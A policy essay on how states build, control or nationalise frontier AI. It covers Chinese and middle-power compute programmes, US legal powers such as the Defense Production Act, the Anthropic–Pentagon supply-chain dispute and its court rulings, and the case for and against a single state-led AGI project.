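Much of the money for Chinese AI is private, and the smaller developers have little of it. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024. Both Chinese companies then raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In January 2025 the state set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and many local governments subsidise computing for start-ups. A month later Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three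 years for cloud and AI infrastructure.

Energy is China's clearest advantage. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its grid produces as much in about a quarter of an hour as Epoch AI estimates it took to train Grok 4. Data centres are also cheap to build there. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes construction costs of about $6 million per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates $14 million per megawatt in the United States for everything except computing hardware, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

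Even if China saves the whole $8 million per megawatt, the saving is less than a fifth of the American total of $44 million, because most of the money goes on chips and other computing hardware. Cheap buildings and power can't make up for a shortage of good chips, which is China's greatest weakness. China has about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States has about 75%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

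China no longer has to send its researchers abroad for training. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. The authorities seem keen to keep such people at home. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to give up their passports. These limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese researchers or learn their methods. They may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming back.

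### What middle powers have bought

A middle power here is a state other than the United States and China with the means to pursue advanced AI. The table compares these states' programmes by how long each one's chips would take to do a training run the size of Grok 4's. It assumes 35% utilisation throughout, and that each Blackwell chip (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) does 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100.

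| Programme | Chips | Status when announced | Time for a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| India: Sarvam, a start-up with state support | 4,096 H100s | Government allotted them in 2025 | 11 years |
| UK: Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer | 5,448 of the H100 generation | Running since 2025 | 8 years |
| France: Mistral's centre near Paris | 13,800 GB300s | Mistral borrowed the money in March 2026 | 16 months |
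| UAE (G42) and Saudi Arabia (Humain) | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | US authorised the exports in November 2025 | 6 months each |
| South Korea: the government's share of an Nvidia deal | Up to 50,000 Blackwell chips | Announced in October 2025 | 4 months |
| EU: one planned "gigafactory" | About 100,000 of the latest chips | Commission proposed it in February 2025 | 2 months |

The times are best cases, because these chips are also used for other work and the ones in the lower rows may arrive late. The public machines already running in 2025 were far too small for a frontier training run, but several of the planned ones would be large enough for a frontier run on the scale of 2025.

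France has the strongest developer in the EU. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as lead investor. Three months later it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, trained on 3,000 Nvidia chips. In 100 days, that many chips could do less than a fiftieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Mistral says the model debuted sixth among open models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes for the better of two answers. That is a respectable result for the hardware, but still some way behind the best open models. The European Commission wants to raise €20 billion, partly from private investors, for up to five AI gigafactories.

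Britain has spent less on building models and more on testing them. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million. The government plans to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030 and has set aside up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies.

Britain also has a recent reason to worry about depending on American models. In autumn 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models from AISI, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The White House restored access after Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, lobbied against the restriction, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan was then due to argue in a speech that Britain should develop more of its own technology.

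South Korea budgeted about 530 billion won (under $400 million) for its contest and asked the teams to reach 95% of the performance of leading global models. It removes teams in stages, which concentrates the money on fewer developers. India's national AI programme has about $1.2 billion over five years, much of it for cheap access to chips. Sarvam used its allotment to train a 105-billion-parameter model designed for Indian languages, which it presented in February 2026.

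Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government intended to put about one trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years into a new company that would train a domestic model. That is an ambitious sum for a middle power, but Anthropic now spends as much on compute and infrastructure in about two months.

The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy but depend on American permission for chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cost about $220 billion to build and equip, based on Epoch AI's figure for typical costs. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and American companies are to operate much of the capacity. OpenAI and its partners plan to use one gigawatt. Saudi Arabia created its own company, Humain, and agreed to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. The American government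 attached security and reporting conditions when it authorised the first large shipments to G42 and Humain.

These deals mostly give the Gulf states data centres on their own soil. The states earn rent, gain experience and can reserve some computing power for themselves, but the most capable models running there will belong to American companies. Data centres in the region are also exposed to attack. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

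### Whether a national model is worth the money

Supporters of a national model see it mainly as insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Washington's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and the dispute over British testing both showed that this access can end at short notice. A state whose tax office or hospitals run on a foreign model would then have to replace it in a hurry. They also expect a credible national model to help the country get better terms from foreign suppliers, and to handle languages, laws and customs that American companies have little reason to study.

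The usual objection to a home-built model is that it will always trail the leading models and cost too much. Public AI's *Airbus for AI*, which favours a joint effort, acknowledges that countries including Canada, Germany, Japan and Britain have struggled to produce competitive AI products. It attributes this to too little funding, lower pay for researchers, regulation and fragmented markets.

A national model that trails the frontier still has some value as insurance, since even a model that is a year behind can process tax returns. But an open-weight model offers much the same protection, and the state only has to store the file and have enough chips to run it. The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only about four months on average, so a national model that is a year behind is a poor substitute. A national model becomes valuable if foreign developers stop publishing weights,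 or if the state can't trust the ones they publish. A sensible policy for most middle powers might be to keep tested open-weight models running on domestic chips, along with a team large enough to train a modest model from scratch. If the state waited for an emergency to form that team, it would take years.

A weak model doesn't give a country much bargaining power either. Britain got its access back by lobbying, and AISI's skill at testing probably helped, because American companies benefit from its findings. The Netherlands has more leverage through ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, than it could get from a weak model.

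Local needs are a better argument for adapting an existing model than for training a new one. Further training on local text can improve a model's performance in a language at a small fraction of the cost of training from scratch, though it works less well for languages that barely appear in the original training data.

### Pooling the effort

Middle powers that are too small to build a frontier model alone could share the cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that the countries outside the United States and China have substantial computing infrastructure and most of the world's top researchers. But the Paris Peace Forum's figures give those countries only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, less than a seventh of the American share. That is probably enough for a frontier training run, but the chips belong to many different owners and are already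 in use for other work.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* therefore proposes that these countries share the first, most expensive stage of training, pool specialised data and pay jointly for experts to label it, without trying to match American spending. They would then pursue research directions that depend less on scale, and sell reliable systems to industries that want more control over their tools. This is sensible if such research directions exist, but if progress keeps depending on scale, sharing costs will save the members money without helping them catch up.

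Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that nine countries found a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence with one another: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which play essential roles in the chip industry. The proposal leaves out Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, presumably to avoid provoking China. France, home of the EU's strongest developer, wouldn't be a founder either, though the founders would invite other countries to join.

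Members would invest in the project and receive a share of the returns. They would also ban frontier training runs outside it, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could no longer train frontier models independently. The American government would have to impose this ban on companies that are currently ahead.

The model for this is Intelsat, which eleven countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat tied votes to investment. The American member began with 61% of the vote, so the others could not outvote it, but important decisions also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 percentage points. Members with more than 26.5 of the remaining 39 points could therefore block the United States by voting together. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%.

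An AGI project would have to settle the same question with far more at stake. If the United States had 61% of the votes under the early rules, its allies could stop a dangerous training run only if members with more than two-thirds of the allied votes opposed it, and they could never order a run that Washington opposed. A 40% cap would give the allies much more influence but Washington much less reason to join. The allies' strongest leverage is their place in the chip supply chain, though using it would also hurt their own companies.

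Belfield's plan for an American-led partnership requires less of its members at the start. Governments and companies would first agree on a pilot project, invest more only if it worked, and bring in the remaining frontier projects later. Agreements with rival states would come last. A pilot would let the members test their security and voting rules before anyone had to give up an independent laboratory. It wouldn't protect them much against losing access to the best models, because American companies would still make those models and Washington could still restrict who used them.

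A pool without the United States would protect its members against an American cut-off, provided they already had their chips. If the United States joined, the pool might have the best model in the world, but allies who joined because they feared losing access would have to negotiate hard over who held the weights.

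## What nationalising an AI company means, and by what legal powers

A government with a frontier AI developer within its borders can take authority over that company instead of building a second one. The most complete way to do this is to nationalise it. The state then owns the company, or assets such as its data centres and model weights, and can choose the managers, keep the profits and sell the business.

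However, a government can control a company without owning it, as when it runs a privately owned factory in wartime. An owner may also have little control, like a pension fund that holds a tenth of a company's shares but doesn't know what its engineers are doing. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue that the American government will gain control of frontier AI step by step, through measures such as contracts, security rules and limits on customers, while the companies stay in private hands. They expect full nationalisation only as a last resort, because the companies are enormous, their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business, and American politicians are reluctant to take over an industry that is ahead of its foreign rivals.

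This seems right as long as officials regard AI as one important technology among several. But most of the obstacles Cheng and Katzke list are drawbacks that a government might well accept if it expected AI to settle the balance of world power within a year or two.

The forms of control run roughly from weak to strong:

| Form | What the state gains | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Use of the models on conditions the company accepts | Make the company sell |
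| Security clearances and embedded officials | A say in who does secret work, and early knowledge of results | Overrule the managers |
| Compulsory orders | Particular goods, services or information, even if the company objects | Run the company |
| Minority shareholding | Some votes, and perhaps a board seat or a veto | Win a vote alone |
| State-directed consortium | Joint plans for research, chips and security at several companies | Keep the profits or sell the businesses |
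| Full ownership | Every decision that belongs to an owner | Make the staff stay |

How much control a government gains through security clearances or a consortium depends on the details. A government that can grant a clearance can also withdraw it, as the United States did in 1954 to Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Consortiums vary in how tightly they bind their members. American law already lets companies make joint plans under official supervision, with some protection from antitrust suits, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an arrangement for medical supplies in 2020. Joining is voluntary, so a consortium that could give orders to OpenAI and Google would need a stronger legal basis.

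### What American law allows

The most useful existing law is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. For a frontier developer, the threat of prison for its executives would be a stronger deterrent than the fine. The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

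If the Pentagon ordered a developer to run an existing model for it during a war, ahead of commercial customers, the government would probably win a legal challenge. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for orders much like this, though the scarce goods then were steel and aluminium.

The government would have more trouble if it wanted the same model without the developer's restrictions on use. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". The company would say its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would reply that a supplier can't escape the Act by writing an exception into its own contract. A developer that had relaxed its policy for some customers would have a weaker case, though it could still point to any limit it had never dropped for anyone.

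An order to retrain the model would be the hardest to defend. Some refusals come from training, so removing them means making a different model, and the same rules allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply. The company could also argue that training shapes what a model writes, so an order to change it would interfere with speech. Retraining would also be much harder in practice than deleting a contract clause, because it needs chips and the cooperation of researchers.

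The current Act does not let the president take over a company. The original version included a power to requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

The leading US Supreme Court case on seizure dates from 1952. That April, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no such power. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will, and later courts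 have largely adopted his view.

A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore look for a statute. One candidate is the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take possession of a company's plant and operate it if the company refuses a compulsory order for certain articles or materials for the armed forces. Congress wrote this power for factories, and it is unclear whether model weights count as "articles or materials".

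Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", which normally means market value. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, and puts its market value at the end of that day at about $1.27 trillion. A CNBC interviewer quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) put it at almost $2 trillion. The gap may come from different ways of counting shares. At these values, buying the whole company would cost between 18% and 29% of the roughly $7 trillion that the federal government spends in a year.

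A government might pay less to copy the weights than to buy the company, but it might still have to pay. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so a company could demand payment even though it still had its own copy. Rules that only make a business less profitable usually require no compensation, which gives a government a strong financial reason to prefer the softer forms of control.

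Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by passing a law that authorised a takeover and set out the procedure, but the law could not exempt the government from paying for what it took.

### The railways and the atom

The United States has taken over whole industries before. In December 1917, with freight jammed on the way to the eastern ports, President Wilson took control of most of the country's railways, using a power Congress had granted the year before. In 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over three earlier years. The government returned control of the railways in March 1920. Shareholders owned them throughout, although people often call the takeover nationalisation.

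Wilson's problem has a fairly close parallel in AI. His officials could send trains over whichever line was free, regardless of who owned it, and a government could similarly pool several developers' chips and decide which training run came first. The 1918 payment formula would work badly for AI companies. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and a company that had lost money for three years would get nothing under the formula, however much investors thought it was worth.

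A bigger difference is that AI models become outdated much faster than locomotives. A locomotive that the government took over in 1917 could pull the same trains in 1920. If the AI frontier keeps rising at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model held unchanged for the same 26 months would end up 30 points behind. To stay at the frontier, the government would have to keep the company's research going at full speed under new management.

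Congress went much further in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that made it. The Act barred patents on atomic weapons and made information about them secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission chose to release it. Private companies still did much of the work under contract, as General Electric did in running the plutonium works at Hanford. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence.

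This precedent fits AI well in one respect, because a state that wanted to control frontier AI would have to control know-how as well as equipment. But the government had paid for the atomic industry from the start, so it had no shareholders to buy out or commercial customers to disappoint. Another difference is that plutonium made in 1947 was still usable decades later, whereas a leading AI model usually loses its lead within about two months.

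A government that nationalised an AI laboratory would also have to persuade its researchers to stay, probably at something near their present salaries. The US government can punish people who reveal secrets, but the Thirteenth Amendment prevents it from forcing them to work. California, where the largest laboratories are, also refuses to enforce most non-compete agreements. Many physicists left Los Alamos for universities after the war, and AI researchers have more places to go. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

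### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest American test of these powers so far began as a contract dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

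In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

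On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. Judge Rita Lin later made much the same point in her ruling.

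Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) recounts.

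The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two separate procurement laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That same morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum justified the designation, was still sending Amodei contract language, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief to the appeals court that the determination itself arrived only on 19 March, ten days after the company had gone to court.

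In a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

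On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, in breach of the Fifth. She also held that the designation didn't fit the law behind it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and defence contractors, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Lin cancelled the designation and made her earlier temporary injunction permanent, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

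The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive.

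The courts' readings of "supply chain risk" can both stand because they applied different statutes. Their conclusions about retaliation are harder to reconcile because both courts were considering the same dispute. The courts also emphasised different facts. Lin described the two disputed limits as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them, while Katsas relied on restrictions trained into the model. Both descriptions could be partly true, because the Pentagon's version of Claude has a usage policy and some safety training.

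Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit. In her view, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report carried by Formosa Deportiva). Her reading seems the better one, because most software comes with limits on its use, and the majority's reading would let the Pentagon treat a great many honest suppliers as security risks. The Pentagon's supporters have a serious reply. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that armed forces can't plan around a vital tool if its maker reserves control over lawful uses. That is a strong reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker one to forbid contractors to use the tool for jobs that the limits don't affect.

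Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, defence contractors must keep Claude out of their covered work for the Pentagon, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with them.

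Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, and that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those limits are considerably broader than the two restrictions in the California court's account. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, also reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

The Pentagon has established, for now, that it can exclude a developer from its supply chain for insisting on limits, but it never tested whether it could compel the developer to drop them. Exclusion has so far failed to give it control over Anthropic. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but it kept its two restrictions and still had a record stock market listing. Exclusion may work better as a warning to smaller companies that depend on military contracts.

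### A government shareholding

Buying shares looks like a gentler way for a government to gain influence. Trump raised the idea of government shareholdings in AI companies in June 2026 and again in October. Altman has reportedly suggested a 5% stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders has made his own proposal. The three men want quite different things from AI policy, and a shareholding can serve different purposes depending on the rights attached to it.

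Five per cent of Anthropic would be worth between $64 billion and $100 billion at the valuations of November 2026. With ordinary shares, the government would get 5% of the votes and of any dividends. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can inspect some company records for a proper purpose, but this right wouldn't normally cover model weights, safety tests or plans for the next training run. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation appoints its directors, so an ordinary 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government almost no say in who runs the company.

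The percentage of a company that a government owns is a poor guide to how much control it has, as two US deals from 2025 show. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth billions of dollars, but got no board seat or special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It has far more control over U.S. Steel, in which it received a single "golden share" when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the firm. That share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad.

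If the aim is to give the public a share of AI profits, non-voting shares would be enough. If the aim is safety or security, the government should bargain for the right to see test results and to block particular decisions, such as the sale of model weights abroad. It could also obtain those rights by law without owning any shares. Owning shares would also create a conflict of interest, because a government that profits when a company's share price rises has a reason to regulate that company gently or treat its competitors harshly.

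### How Beijing directs private laboratories

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies, but the state has more influence over them than the US government has over American developers. Part of this influence comes from law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and companies must let Communist Party members form a party organisation inside them. Regulators also assess chatbots before companies offer them to the public.

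The state also uses small shareholdings. In 2021 a fund backed by China's internet regulator bought 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's largest AI developers. In return it could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary ran news and video services, so the purpose was most likely to control content. There is little public evidence that the director influences AI research.

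Officials steer research more openly by assigning tasks and handing out money. In 2017 China's science ministry chose private companies to lead national work in particular fields, including Baidu for self-driving cars and Alibaba for city management. State investment funds and subsidised computing now give start-ups a reason to follow official priorities. Control over passports, described earlier for DeepSeek's staff, also gives the state power over researchers that an American government would struggle to justify in court.

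Much of this works because companies know what can happen if they resist. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the regulators had stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Anthropic also quarrelled publicly with its government, but it could sue, win part of its case and list its shares while the rest was still in dispute. A Chinese developer could not realistically do the same, so an official request can have much of the force of an order.

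State direction can still run into technical limits. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site to help. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, and the difficulties delayed the model.

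## The arguments for and against a single state-led project

A government with authority over several AI companies has to decide whether to merge them or leave them separate. Some people want the United States to combine its frontier developers into one government-directed project that would pool their chips, researchers and methods. They usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

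### Aschenbrenner's Project and the commission's

Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the best-known version of a state-led project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, mainly as a prediction. He expected officials to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, after AI did something alarming such as hacking critical systems by itself, and a government project to be running by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The companies might stay private. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and expects the laboratories to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

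He also thinks this would be the least bad outcome. The project would aim at superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. He believes a company couldn't protect it from all-out Chinese espionage. He expects that companies racing each other would neglect safety, and that regulators would be too slow in a year when the situation changed every week. Someone would also have to keep such systems away from hostile states and terrorists. Once the danger had passed, private firms could develop civilian uses, as Boeing used its bomber technology to build airliners.

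Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked out how to run one. But he thinks such a project is inevitable, so he wants it to start early, before anyone steals the weights.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI and cloud companies, and it wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority. The plan was milder than its name suggests because it didn't ask the companies to merge.

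Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In February 2025 Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* described wide support in both parties for beating China, but little interest in regulating AI companies. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* treats Stargate, a privately funded data-centre plan by OpenAI and its partners, as a step towards Aschenbrenner's Project. Stargate's planned spending of about $100 billion a year is a similar share of the economy to the Manhattan Project's at its peak. But Stargate builds capacity for one company and doesn't bring rivals together. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his order compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives government scientists AI tools but leaves the developers separate.

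Aschenbrenner's forecast has been more accurate about the mood than about how AI development would be organised. Claude Mythos Preview's simulated attack in April 2026 was roughly the kind of alarming demonstration he had expected. Two months later, the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) called for a new model of partnership between government and industry. But the developers were still competing in November, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. They could still merge by 2028, but the merger would now have to include a company with public shareholders.

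### Whether one project would be harder to rob

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a detailed comparison by the research organisation Forethought, identifies some clear security advantages of a merged project. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and closer help from the intelligence agencies.

An example with invented numbers shows what this might be worth. Suppose four laboratories each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is:

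1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

By this measure, a single project is more secure only if its yearly risk is below 34%. It could have three times the risk of any one of the four laboratories and still meet that condition. But the project would hold every laboratory's best methods as well as the leading model, so thieves would try harder. Suppose each laboratory's 10% risk comes from one serious attempt a year. If the single project halves each attempt's chance of success to 5% but attracts eight attempts a year instead of four, its risk is 1 − 0.95⁸, which is also 34%.

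The four risks probably aren't independent, because the laboratories use similar chips and software and hire from the same pool of people. One flaw could expose all of them. If such a shared failure has a 5% chance of occurring each year, and each laboratory's total risk stays at 10%, the chance of at least one theft falls to about 23%. If the laboratories always failed together, it would be only 10%, and a merged project would have to be safer than any one laboratory to be an improvement. However, shared flaws also make it more likely that all four sets of weights are stolen in the same year. That chance is one in 10,000 if the risks are independent, but at least one in 20 with the shared failure.

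The calculation also counts every theft as equally bad. If only the best model matters, a single project is safer only if its theft risk is below the leading laboratory's 10%. In 2026 the top few models were so close that the second or third would have been nearly as useful to a thief, which supports using the calculation's higher figure.

The Manhattan Project had spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, largely copied the American design. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If that is true, merging the laboratories into a single project could bring in spies along with the researchers it needs.

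A government could also help to protect several companies without merging them. Belfield expects that companies won't adopt the strictest security measures on their own. Staff would face intrusive vetting, work in windowless rooms and leave their phones outside. An American company also generally can't reject foreign applicants because of their nationality unless the government requires it. These are good reasons for the state to set the rules and help companies follow them, but it could apply those rules to four companies as easily as to one.

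Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the skill to break in and a stronger motive to do it. That seems right, and it makes the security case for merging much weaker than the one for government help.

### Whether it would be safer

A company that delays a model for further tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy has allowed it to relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer gets ahead. A single project could set one threshold for stopping work, and no domestic rival would profit when it stopped.

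However, teams inside a single project can still compete for chips and prestige, and regulation could slow a race between separate companies. Forethought adds that competition helps safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A secret project would lose much of this outside scrutiny. In the Hugging Face case, for instance, it was the victim that disclosed the attack.

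The Manhattan Project had no domestic rival, and it didn't slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945, even though fear of a German bomb had been the original reason for it. Its scientists tested their bomb that July. This suggests that governments find new reasons to continue large projects, though the evidence is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards to make a centralised project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralise. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities quickly and could dissent without being punished. The project would have rules for emergency pauses, a board of technical experts with binding powers, and auditors working alongside a separate team that estimated the risk of catastrophe. It would also plan for foreign crises, develop ways to verify treaties, and limit how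 far AI systems could take over its research.

Under her pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The board would also vote before training began, after its first stage, before staff used the model in their own work, and before the model gained access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

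For comparison, she notes that American reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for models far more capable than today's, so she expects that following her rules strictly would delay AGI.

A government that had merged its AI industry to beat China might not accept that delay. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its powers by law, which would make them harder to ignore, but Congress can change the law. Congress could also impose many of the same checks on private companies. A merger adds most to safety if Aschenbrenner is right that events will move too fast for regulators, but then officials would also have very little time to combine several large companies and get the new organisation working.

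### How foreign rivals would react

Merging American developers could, in theory, reduce the pressure to race China. The United States might gain a larger lead by pooling its chips, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage.

If four equal laboratories combined all their chips for one training run, that run would be four times as large as any of them could do alone. With training compute growing fivefold a year, each would otherwise reach that size in about ten months (ln 4 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years). The project would gain this time only once, and would gain less in practice because many of the chips are busy serving customers. If China also merged four equal laboratories, both countries would gain ten months and the American lead, measured in time, would stay the same.

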